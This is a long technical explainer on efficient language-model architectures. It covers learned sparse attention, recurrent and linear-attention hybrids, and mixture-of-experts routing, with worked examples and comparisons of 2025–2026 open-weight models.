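The scorer now does most of the remaining reading. Its computation still grows with the square of the text length because it compares every token with all earlier ones, although each comparison takes little computation. *SparDA* (2026) reports timings for MiniCPM4.1-8B, a small model that selects blocks of tokens. At 128K tokens, choosing the blocks took about as long as attending to them in prefill and was the bottleneck in decoding. A redesigned scorer made the selection about 2.5 times faster in prefill.

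The designs that followed DeepSeek's in 2026 differ mainly in how they score the context. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design that selects contiguous blocks of tokens, which chips can read more efficiently than scattered tokens. The design scores every token and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token, and each group of attention heads selects its own blocks. In a 109-billion-parameter model, it reduced the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a context of one million tokens. Tan and colleagues expect the speedup to be limited because the scorer still has to examine every token.

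Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention shortens the scan by averaging the scorer's keys over blocks of four tokens before scoring, which leaves a quarter as many keys to compare. It then reads the original tokens of the chosen blocks. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, share one scorer among every four layers. In the example, either method would reduce the scorer's keys from 1 GiB to 0.25 GiB.

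Faster attention also speeds up only part of the model. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) added block selection to two Qwen3.5 models without retraining them. In its tests at 512K tokens, the full-attention layers processed a prompt about four times as fast, but the whole model was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast because the other layers took as long as before. Decoding was 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast. At one million tokens, the whole model processed a prompt about 3 times as fast and decoded 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast.

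### Compressing the cache before selecting from it

*DeepSeek-V4* merges neighboring tokens to shrink the cache and combines this with selection. Its layers alternate between two designs. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges every few tokens into one cache entry by taking a weighted average with learned weights. A scorer then selects which entries the model attends to. Each entry draws on twice as many tokens as it replaces, so neighboring entries overlap. In heavily compressed attention, each entry replaces many more tokens, and the model attends to all the entries. Every layer also reads the most recent tokens uncompressed.

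Each entry serves as both key and value for all heads, so this is multi-query attention again. But the entries are wider than in the example, with 512 numbers each in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which leaves more room to describe each token.

With a context of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per generated token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. DeepSeek says V4's cache is about 2% of the size that grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads of dimension 128 would need at 16 bits. Part of that reduction comes from storing most of the cached numbers at 8 bits.

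DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing both the cache and the selections across layers. Two of its 40 layers attend only to a local window. Four build a long-range cache and score every entry in it. Four more reuse an existing cache but make a new selection from a shortlist of at most 16,384 entries that an earlier layer prepared. The other 30 reuse both the cache and the selection. Every layer still computes its own queries, and each layer with long-range attention reads 512 selected entries.

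Three of the four long-range caches hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for every token, so the whole model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 are for 512 four-bit numbers and their scaling factors and 68 are for the scorer's key. Multiplying 2.5 by 356 gives the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash. At that rate, a text of 131,072 tokens takes 0.11 GiB, but this isn't a fair comparison with the example because this model has fewer layers and stores numbers in fewer bits.

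The computation per generated token also depends little on context length. It increases by only a quarter when the context grows 256-fold, from 4K to one million tokens.

The effect on long-context accuracy is harder to judge. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scores 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on more data. Its scores rose much more on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from 68.3 to 74.1, and on the programming test HumanEval, from 69.5 to 79.4. The small gain on long documents could mean that the smaller cache reduces accuracy somewhat, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

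### Missed evidence and distant facts

Selection fails when the scorer ranks a relevant token too low, or when the evidence is spread over more tokens than the layer is allowed to read. Selecting whole blocks adds another risk, because averaging over a block can hide a single important token. These errors affect only one query at a time, because the missed token stays in the cache and later queries can still read it. Merging tokens, however, permanently loses any detail that the merged entry leaves out.

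Accuracy drops first on exact retrieval. MiniMax's model matched full attention on most benchmarks, but a gap remained in retrieving facts from long contexts. To close it, the researchers suggest training longer with selection, reading more blocks or using a better scorer. In the Qwen3.5 experiments, a 35-billion-parameter model stayed close to full attention up to one million tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy when finding one fact among many similar ones, especially at one million tokens. It did about as well as with full attention when collecting several values or answering questions that combined facts from different documents. It still scored higher on retrieval than a 2-billion-parameter model with full attention, which took about as long to process a prompt of 512K tokens.

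Training matters here because the Qwen3.5 models were trained without block selection, whereas DeepSeek and MiniMax trained theirs with it. Tan and colleagues conclude that trained sparse attention can match full attention if it reads a suitable number of tokens for the task.

Ding proved that selection can also fail for a more basic reason, which is that a model may have to combine information from the whole text before it knows what to look up. The proof uses a task with a table of N bits and several other blocks of bits. Each block determines one bit of an address by whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and the correct answer is the table entry at that address. Two layers of full attention can solve every case. A sparse model with L layers that each select k tokens does barely better than guessing if k is well below N^(1/(L−1)) and each token's vector holds little information.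 This can happen even when a chain of selections could reach every token in the text.

The same paper shows that sparse attention can solve the task when k^(L−1) is greater than N. With 2,048 selected tokens, three layers are enough for a table of up to 4.2 million bits, and current models have dozens of layers. The proof therefore doesn't show that these models would fail at this task with contexts of a million tokens, or that training would find the solution.

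Ding suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. The evidence is that the gap widened as open-weight developers adopted selection. Ding acknowledges that differences in training compute, data and post-training could also explain the widening gap. Closed models may also use sparse attention.

### What leading open-weight models use

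Tan and colleagues compared the attention designs of eleven high-scoring open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Several include recurrent layers, which replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | Learned selection, with cache and selections shared across layers |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | 60 sliding-window layers and 10 full layers, all grouped-query |
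| K2-Horizon-375B | September | Full grouped-query attention in every layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August | Selected and heavily compressed entries |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Latent attention with learned selection |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34 recurrent layers and 11 with learned selection |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Three recurrent layers for each layer with learned selection |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T and Qwen3.8-27B | August | Three recurrent layers for each full grouped-query layer |
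| Kimi K3 | July | Three recurrent layers for each latent-attention layer |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 57 layers with learned selection of blocks and 3 full layers |

Six of the eleven models in the table use learned selection, and only K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer. Later releases have moved further toward selection. According to Ding, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, replaced its full-attention layers with DeepSeek's form of sparse attention, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max selects blocks of four tokens. All eleven, including the models whose layers are mostly recurrent, keep some layers that can look up individual entries from the earlier text.

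## Recurrent layers and hybrids with attention

Five of the eleven models in that table consist mostly of recurrent layers. Each of these layers carries a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state, from one token to the next, so its memory use and computation per generated token stay the same however long the text gets. The newer recurrent layers come from a rearrangement of attention, so they can be trained in parallel, unlike LSTMs.

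### Attention without the softmax

In ordinary attention, each output is an average of values v_s whose weights are proportional to the exponential of a query–key score. The exponential can't be split into a part for the query and a part for the key, so the layer has to keep every key for later queries. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the plain dot product as the weight. The sum over all tokens s up to t then regroups:

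o_t = Σ v_s (k_sᵀ q_t) = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ) q_t

The part in brackets no longer contains the query. It is a matrix, S_t, which the layer can update as each token arrives:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, o_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of a value entry and a key entry. The Linear Transformer of 2020 stayed closer to softmax, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models*. It made all entries of queries and keys positive, then divided each output by the sum of the weights. Many later designs omit the division and normalize the output instead.

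With heads of dimension 128, each head's state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. In the earlier example with 64 heads per layer, the states take 2 MiB per layer, as much as the grouped-query cache takes for 512 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the grouped-query cache takes 512 MiB per layer, 256 times as much as the states.

Training usually avoids following the recurrence token by token by cutting the text into chunks, comparing the tokens within each chunk directly, and using the state for everything before that chunk. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, but this doesn't make training faster than softmax attention on short texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier studies in which linear attention became faster than softmax attention from about 8,000 tokens.

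### Overlapping keys, decay and the delta rule

A small example shows what the state loses. Suppose values are single numbers, and the layer stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and then 20 under the similar key (0.8, 0.6). The state is

S = 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.8, 0.6) = (26, 12)

A query equal to the first key returns 26 instead of 10, and a query equal to the second returns 28 instead of 20. The keys have a dot product of 0.8, so each result includes 80% of the other key's value. Softmax attention can avoid this, because a long enough query puts nearly all the weight on the closest key.

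One remedy is decay, which shrinks the old state before each addition:

S_t = α S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.99, an item loses half its weight in about 69 tokens. RetNet and Lightning Attention give each head its own fixed α, so different heads can cover different lengths of text. Later designs compute α from the current token, which lets the model keep its state through filler and clear it when the subject changes. But a single α for the whole head weakens every item in the state, including those that don't conflict with the new one.

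The delta rule changes only what the state holds under the new key. The layer first checks what the state returns for that key, then writes the difference between this and the new value:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

β_t sets how much of the error to correct. In the example with β = 1, the state already returns 8 for the second key, so the layer adds only 12 under it. The second key then returns 20. The first returns 19.6, which is still wrong but closer to 10 than with plain addition. The rule helps most when a text replaces a fact. If the layer stores 10 and later 20 under the same key, plain addition returns 30, while the delta rule returns 20. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S k_t and v_t, so the layer in effect trains a small linear model on the text as it goes.

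Gated DeltaNet, published in 2024, combines both remedies:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*, replaces the single α_t with a separate rate for each of the 128 entries of the key. One part of the state can then forget quickly while another holds on to its contents. According to Tan and colleagues, designs from 2026 go further and control erasing and writing separately.

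### State-space models

Another line of research reached nearly the same layer from the study of dynamical systems. A state-space model describes how a hidden state h changes as inputs x arrive:

h_t = Ā h_(t−1) + B̄ x_t, r_t = C h_t

Ā determines how much of the old state carries over, B̄ adds the input to it, and C produces the output r_t from the result. In S4, an early version, these matrices are the same at every position. The effect of an input then depends only on how many steps ago it arrived, so training can compute all outputs at once as a convolution. But the layer also has to add a name and a filler word to the state in the same way.

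Mamba, from 2023, makes the process selective by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. The step size sets the decay through Ā = exp(ΔA), where A is a learned matrix. For a single entry with A = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and a step of 3 keeps 5%. The model can take tiny steps through irrelevant words and a large step when new information should replace the old. A convolution no longer works, because the effect of an earlier token now depends on the tokens in between. Mamba instead uses a scan, which repeatedly merges neighboring updates so a chip can handle many positions in parallel.

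Mamba-2 simplified the decay to one number a_t per head. In the notation used above, its update is

S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + u_t b_tᵀ, with output S_t c_t

With u as the value, b as the key and c as the query, this is linear attention with an input-dependent decay and no delta rule. A version of Mamba-3 reads and writes the state in several directions for each token. This adds arithmetic but hardly any memory traffic, so decoding can be almost as fast.

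### Limits on exact recall

No update rule can store unlimited text in a fixed-size state. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ configurations, and random text from GPT-3's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits per token, so beyond some length two different texts must end in the same state. The 2 MiB state of one layer has enough bits for about a million tokens, but overlapping keys cause errors much sooner. At most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular in 128 dimensions, so any further item interferes with some of the others. A recurrent layer also has to discard information before it processes the question, whereas attention can search the text afterwards.

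In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and their team tested recall in small models with two layers and two heads. The models had to reverse a random sequence, look up the values for several keys, or track 64 separate stacks. As the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention stayed the most accurate on all three tasks. Gated DeltaNet learned the first two more slowly, and Mamba-2 failed at all three. These results suggest that the delta rule matters more for recall than decay does. Even so, the paper calls long-context retrieval the main bottleneck for models built only from linear attention.

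Common benchmarks can miss the problem because their questions are short. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several types of recurrent layer, each combined with different numbers of full-attention layers. For six types at 340 million parameters, the best mixtures averaged between 43.6% and 45.6% on six short tests. The best Gated DeltaNet model on these tests had no full attention.

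### Mixing recurrent and attention layers

Developers therefore combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers that can look up any earlier token. Replacing the 48 sliding-window layers in the earlier grouped-query example with recurrent ones would reduce memory only from 8.2 GiB to 8.1. Unlike a sliding-window layer, a recurrent layer can carry information from any distance, though not exactly. Researchers disagree about which works better, and one 2026 paper is titled *Sliding-window beats linear attention*.

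To choose a ratio of recurrent to attention layers, the Kimi team trained 16-layer models with equal compute. The attention layers used DeepSeek's latent attention. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.66 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. Three to one was slightly better than one to one and much more efficient to run. Seven to one matched three to one on training perplexity but was worse on the held-out text, which differed from the training data.

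The team then trained a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 51.0 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. On eight measures at a context of 128K tokens, the hybrid averaged 54.5 and the full-attention model 52.2, although the hybrid was slightly behind on three of them, including LongBench-V2.

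The hybrid's advantage on long texts seems to depend on design details. Its attention layers have no position encoding, since the decay in the recurrent layers already favors recent tokens. With rotary encoding in the attention layers, the hybrid's average fell to 51.8, just below full attention. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2. All three hybrids used fewer resources on long contexts than full attention, but only one also had a higher average score.

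The hybrid saves more memory and time as the context gets longer. Its cache is up to 75% smaller than the full-attention model's, because three in four layers no longer need one. It processed prompts of up to 16K tokens about as fast as the full-attention model, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512K tokens and 2.9 times as fast at one million. Decoding throughput at one million tokens was up to 6 times as high, partly because the smaller caches leave room for more simultaneous requests.

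Other developers have settled on similar proportions:

| Model | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01, MiniMax-M1 | January and June 2025 | 7 in 8, Lightning Attention | Full |
| Nemotron-H | April 2025 | Mamba, with irregular spacing | Full |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | September 2025 to April 2026 | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | Full |
| MiniCPM-SALA | February 2026 | 3 in 4, Lightning Attention | Sparse |
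| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93, Kimi Delta Attention | Full, latent |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 of 45, Kimi Delta Attention | Sparse |

Alibaba uses full attention in a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers across model sizes. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists 10 full-attention layers out of 40 in the 35-billion-parameter model, 12 of 48 at 122 billion and 15 of 60 at 397 billion. Nvidia's Nemotron-H spaces its attention layers more widely and less evenly.

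Compute in the remaining full-attention layers still grows quadratically with sequence length, so some developers have made those layers sparse, as Kimi did in K3.1 Pro. That change left the model's 69 recurrent layers unchanged, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

A developer can also make a hybrid by converting a trained transformer, but then has to decide which attention layers to keep. Tan and colleagues describe a method that first replaces all the attention layers and trains the new model to imitate the original. It then restores attention one layer at a time and measures how much closer the output gets to the original's, which shows where attention matters most.

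### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax used recurrent layers in two generations of models, then dropped them. Its M2 model, released in October 2025, uses full grouped-query attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explains the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The first was quality. During development of MiniMax-01, small hybrids matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and LongBench. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on several linked facts. The team built a new test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses remained. Sun adds that harder tasks require more compute for a statistically reliable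 comparison.

The other reasons concern software and hardware. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and MiniMax ran into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning for M1. Reusing computation across requests is also harder. A server can cut a KV cache at any token and reuse the first part for another request with the same opening. A recurrent state summarizes the text only up to one point, so the server has to save a copy at every point it may need to return to. Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens and discards the wrong ones, also requires returning to an earlier state. Sun considered all of these problems solvable.

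*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives measurements for hybrids with sliding windows, but MiniMax published no scores for the reasoning deficits of its recurrent hybrids. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, full attention and the window hybrid both scored 99 at 32K tokens. At 128K, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. After fine-tuning, the hybrid did worse on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (50.2 against 54.7) but better on some shorter agent tasks. MiniMax had made these hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention. According to Sun, the attention patterns for retrieval form early in pretraining, and later training can barely change them. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might therefore do better.

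Design differences may explain much of the disagreement between the MiniMax and Kimi reports. MiniMax used seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, and its Lightning Attention has a fixed decay and no delta rule. Kimi's tests favored fewer recurrent layers per attention layer and a more precise update. No published experiment compares the two designs at MiniMax's scale. MiniMax kept working on more efficient attention, and *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025) objects to the popular reading that the company had declared it dead. MiniMax's next generation, M3, uses mostly sparse attention and has no recurrent layers.

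### The Alibaba inventory

The inventory by Tan and colleagues at Alibaba covers 59 release records from 14 model lineages, dated from 2022 to September 22, 2026. Models released together count as one record if they share the same attention design. Developers have increasingly mixed types of attention within a model rather than converging on one type. Of the 58 classifiable records, 32 use one type throughout and 26 are hybrids.

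"Hybrid" is a broad label here. It includes models that combine sliding windows with full attention and have no recurrent layers. Counting the recurrent designs in the survey's list separately gives a different picture:

| Period | Classified records | Hybrids | Hybrids with recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| 2026, to September 22 | 27 | 17 | 9 |

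The share of hybrids rose from 36% to 63% between the last two periods, but the share with recurrent layers rose only from 24% to 33%. Seven of the fifteen recurrent hybrids are Alibaba's own Qwen models. Excluding those, the number of recurrent hybrids fell from five in 2024–2025 to three in 2026. Much of the growth in hybrids therefore comes from mixing different kinds of attention, and recurrent layers have spread less widely than the overall figure suggests.

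Qwen, like MiniMax, has changed direction between generations, moving from full attention to recurrent layers with full attention, and then in one model to recurrent layers with sparse attention. Developers agree more on the ratio of recurrent to attention layers than on which mechanism to use. All five recurrent hybrids among the eleven high-scoring models have close to three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The survey took these eleven from a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It warns against crediting their scores to their attention designs, because the models also differ in size, training and reasoning budget.

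When a developer hasn't disclosed a design, the survey marks it as undisclosed instead of inferring it. Only one of the 59 records, Kimi k1.5 from January 2025, is marked this way, and the survey leaves it out of its percentages. The count is low because all 14 lineages in the survey are publicly documented. GPT, Claude and Gemini are not among them, so the finding that designs are diversifying applies only to models whose developers describe them.

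## Mixture-of-experts layers

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward networks, and an ordinary (dense) model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Extra experts therefore add almost no arithmetic, but they take up memory, and the system has to move tokens to wherever their experts are.

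### Routing a token

Each layer has a router, a small matrix with one row per expert. In the version that Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) describe in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, the layer takes the dot product of each row with the token's vector x and squeezes it into a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. It runs the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ fᵢ(x), with gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

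Both sums cover only the K selected experts, and fᵢ is expert i, usually a SwiGLU network. If four experts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and K is 2, the first two run with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two don't run for this token. Many models also have shared experts, which bypass the router and run for every token.

### Total and active parameters in Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts per layer and runs 16 of them for each token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*. A projection shortens the model's vectors from 7,168 entries to 3,584 before they reach the routed experts, and another restores the full width afterwards. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072, or 33.0 million parameters in total. The two shared experts work at full width and have 66.1 million parameters each.

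| Part of one layer | Stored (millions) | Used per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 29,595.0 | 528.5 |
| Shared experts | 132.1 | 132.1 |
| Projections to and from the shorter vector | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Router | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Total | 29,784.9 | 718.4 |

In each mixture-of-experts layer, 880 experts with a combined 29.07 billion parameters stay idle for each token. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active. The inactive parameters total about 92 times 29.07 billion, so 92 of the 93 layers seem to have experts. These 92 layers account for 66 billion of the active parameters, and most of the other 38 billion must be in attention. A dense model with 2.78 trillion parameters would need about 27 times as much arithmetic per token.

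### Keeping the experts busy

Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router learns to select it more often. An expert that the router doesn't select produces no output, so it gets no gradient and doesn't improve. The model then has far fewer useful parameters than it stores, and the overused experts become bottlenecks.

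The older remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form for n experts:

L = L_task + λ n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of routed tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts (n = 4) and even routing, n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ equals 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, it equals 4. Because fᵢ comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient, so training can lower the penalty only through Pᵢ, and it pushes Pᵢ down hardest for the busiest experts.

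That pressure can make the model's predictions worse, since it also moves tokens away from the experts best suited to them. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that a small λ leaves the load uneven, while a large one harms the model's performance. It instead gives each expert a bias bᵢ and selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of experts that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of the others. In the example above, biases of −0.1 for the second expert and +0.1 for the third would change their selection scores to 0.5 and 0.6, so the third would run instead of the second. The output weights would still come from the original scores, 0.9 and 0.5. The bias changes which experts run without adding a gradient of its own.

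DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses this method. Sarkar's team needed several additions to keep training stable, including some randomness in the choice of candidates, and kept a small balancing loss within each text. With 896 experts, fixed steps for adjusting the biases become harder to tune. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 instead calculates each bias directly from the distribution of router scores.

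### Smaller experts and more of them

Developers have also split experts into smaller ones. A layer that runs 2 of 8 experts can choose them in 28 ways. If each expert is split into four and the layer runs 8 of 32, the stored and active parameters stay the same, but the number of possible combinations rises to 10.5 million. Raschka notes that DeepSeek-V3 runs nine experts with a hidden width of 2,048 for each token, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick runs two with a width of 8,192.

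Splitting experts into smaller ones eventually stops helping. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found the lowest loss when an expert's hidden width was about a sixth of the model's width. In the runs by Sarkar's team, the benefit had already leveled off at about a third to two thirds. Uneven routing may explain part of the difference, because Tian and colleagues found that it shifts the optimum toward larger experts.

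Shared experts probably help because the model needs to learn common patterns only once, which frees the routed experts to specialize. Tian and colleagues got the best results with a small proportion of shared experts and recommend a single one for large models, though K3 has two.

Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, follows the growth in the number of experts:

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
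|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot chose K2's design after finding that adding experts kept lowering the loss at fixed compute. K3 selects a smaller fraction of its routed experts than K2 (1.8% against 2.1%) but uses a slightly larger fraction of its total parameters, so by the second measure the trend toward sparsity paused.

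### How much training compute the design saves

In 2020, Google's GShard used mixture-of-experts layers in a 600-billion-parameter translation model. A year later, Google's Switch Transformer sent each token to just one expert and pretrained up to seven times as fast as a dense T5 model on the same hardware.

Tian and colleagues reported a similar figure with a modern design. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores with less than a seventh of the compute. In their smaller experiments, the saving grew with the training budget.

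Other estimates are closer to 2× or 3×. Gundlach and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 2× in their total for algorithmic progress. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion parameters, uses 2.8 billion of them per token and performs about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model. Tian and colleagues count this as a gain of about 2.5×. Their own model uses 4.9% of its parameters per token, compared with 17.5% for DeepSeekMoE, and this greater sparsity probably explains much of the gap between 2.5× and 7×. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* also reports a gain of about 2.5×, but that figure compares K3 with K2, which already used mixture-of-experts layers, and includes changes to attention, training and data.

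The answer also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. If active parameters and training tokens are fixed, extra experts add almost no compute. Tian and colleagues varied the number of experts this way, from 2 to 256. At equal compute, more experts always gave lower loss within that range, up to the sparsest setting, with 0.8% of experts active.

The dense model looks much better when memory is fixed. The 17.5-billion-parameter mixture was only about as good as a dense model a third of its size, so someone with room for 17.5 billion parameters and plenty of compute would do better to train a dense model that uses all of them. Sarkar's team cites an earlier study that supports this, which found that for a given total size, the best sparsity falls as the training budget grows.

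A developer renting a cluster has a fixed amount of chip time, and sparse models get fewer operations out of it. Sarkar's team fitted a loss formula to about 150 training runs and combined it with a model of how fast different designs run on Nvidia B200 chips. At a fixed number of operations, the sparsest design always had the lowest predicted loss. But on 512 chips it took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest. If a sparse design needed one-seventh as many operations but took 1.7 times as long per operation, it would use about a quarter of the chip time.

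For a fixed cluster and training time, the best designs left roughly 92% to 96% of parameters inactive. For 256 chips and 20 days, the predicted best model had 96 experts per layer and ran two of them. Another design could complete 58% more operations in the same time but had a higher predicted loss, so the best model was neither the sparsest nor the fastest. In real training runs, a model with smaller experts led one with larger experts and twice as many total parameters for much of the training when the two were compared by operations. When they were compared by chip time, the model with larger experts pulled ahead much earlier.

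These savings also depend on having enough text. Tian and colleagues estimate that, at the largest budget in their allocation experiments, a mixture-of-experts model should be trained on about 1.6 times as many tokens as a dense one. Repeating text is a poor substitute because mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). The gain also varies by task. Earlier work cited in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning, so a saving measured on factual questions could overstate the benefit for mathematics.

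### Memory, traffic and small batches

Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 5.56 terabytes, enough to fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The parameters that one token uses would take up only 0.2 terabytes. Storing all the weights at 4 bits would reduce the total to about 1.4 terabytes.

Because the experts are spread over many chips, each token's vector must travel to its experts and the results must travel back. In the system that Li and colleagues built for K3, each entry takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. For 16 experts and 3,584 entries, that is up to 172 kilobytes per token in each layer, or about 16 megabytes across 92 layers. Without the shorter vectors, the traffic would double. Raschka notes that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses essentially the same compression.

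Chips also wait for one another, so if one chip's experts receive twice the average number of tokens, the others may be idle for about half of that step. Good balance over a whole training run doesn't prevent this, because a single batch may consist mostly of code or of one language.

Small batches also save less than in a dense model, because different requests use different experts. In K3, 64 tokens choosing experts at random would need about 613 of the 896 experts in a layer, so the system would read most of the weights and use each expert it read for fewer than two tokens on average. An expert receives on average one token for every 56 in the batch, so reaching 240 tokens per expert, the balance point for 16-bit weights on the TPU v5e, would take more than 13,000 simultaneous requests.

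Li and colleagues timed one K3 feed-forward layer on 32 chips. It took 128 microseconds with 2 tokens per chip and 240 microseconds with 128 per chip, so processing 64 times as many tokens took less than twice as long.

### Why price and speed reveal little about size

The arithmetic per token gives a reasonable idea of a dense model's size, but mixture-of-experts models that do the same arithmetic per token can differ greatly in size. If K3 had 224 routed experts per layer instead of 896 and still ran 16 of them for each token, it would have about 0.74 trillion parameters instead of 2.78 trillion, with almost the same arithmetic per token. A provider with enough traffic to keep all the experts in use could run either version at a similar cost per token, although the larger one would need more chips.

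Speed is also a poor guide to a model's total size. For a single request, the system reads only the active parameters for each token, so the time per token depends on their number and precision. In larger batches it reads more of the stored experts, but a customer can't see the batch size, the number of chips or the precision. Price depends on these unknowns too, as well as on the provider's profit margin. Outside estimates of a closed model's total size therefore depend heavily on assumptions about its sparsity, which its developer can change without changing the arithmetic per token.

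## Training losses beyond predicting the next token

A developer can also change the training loss without changing the network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said in 2021 that the company would do this for GPT-4.

### Altman's remark about GPT-4

Altman answered questions at an online meetup of about 250 people. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI*, no recording exists. The article relies on one user's summary, which was later taken down at Altman's request. It lists several expectations for GPT-4, including a size close to GPT-3's, much more training compute and a longer context, but doesn't mention a different loss.

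That part comes from an early 2023 discussion among readers of a GPT-4 forecast. One of them recalled the remark and asked what effect a new loss would have. Someone suggested UL2, a mixture of training tasks from Google, in reply. The evidence for the remark is weak. One attendee at the meetup objected that the notes misrepresented some answers, and the note-taker replied that the notes were neither verbatim nor complete. Plans may also have changed, since Altman reportedly described GPT-4 as a text-only model but the finished model accepts images.

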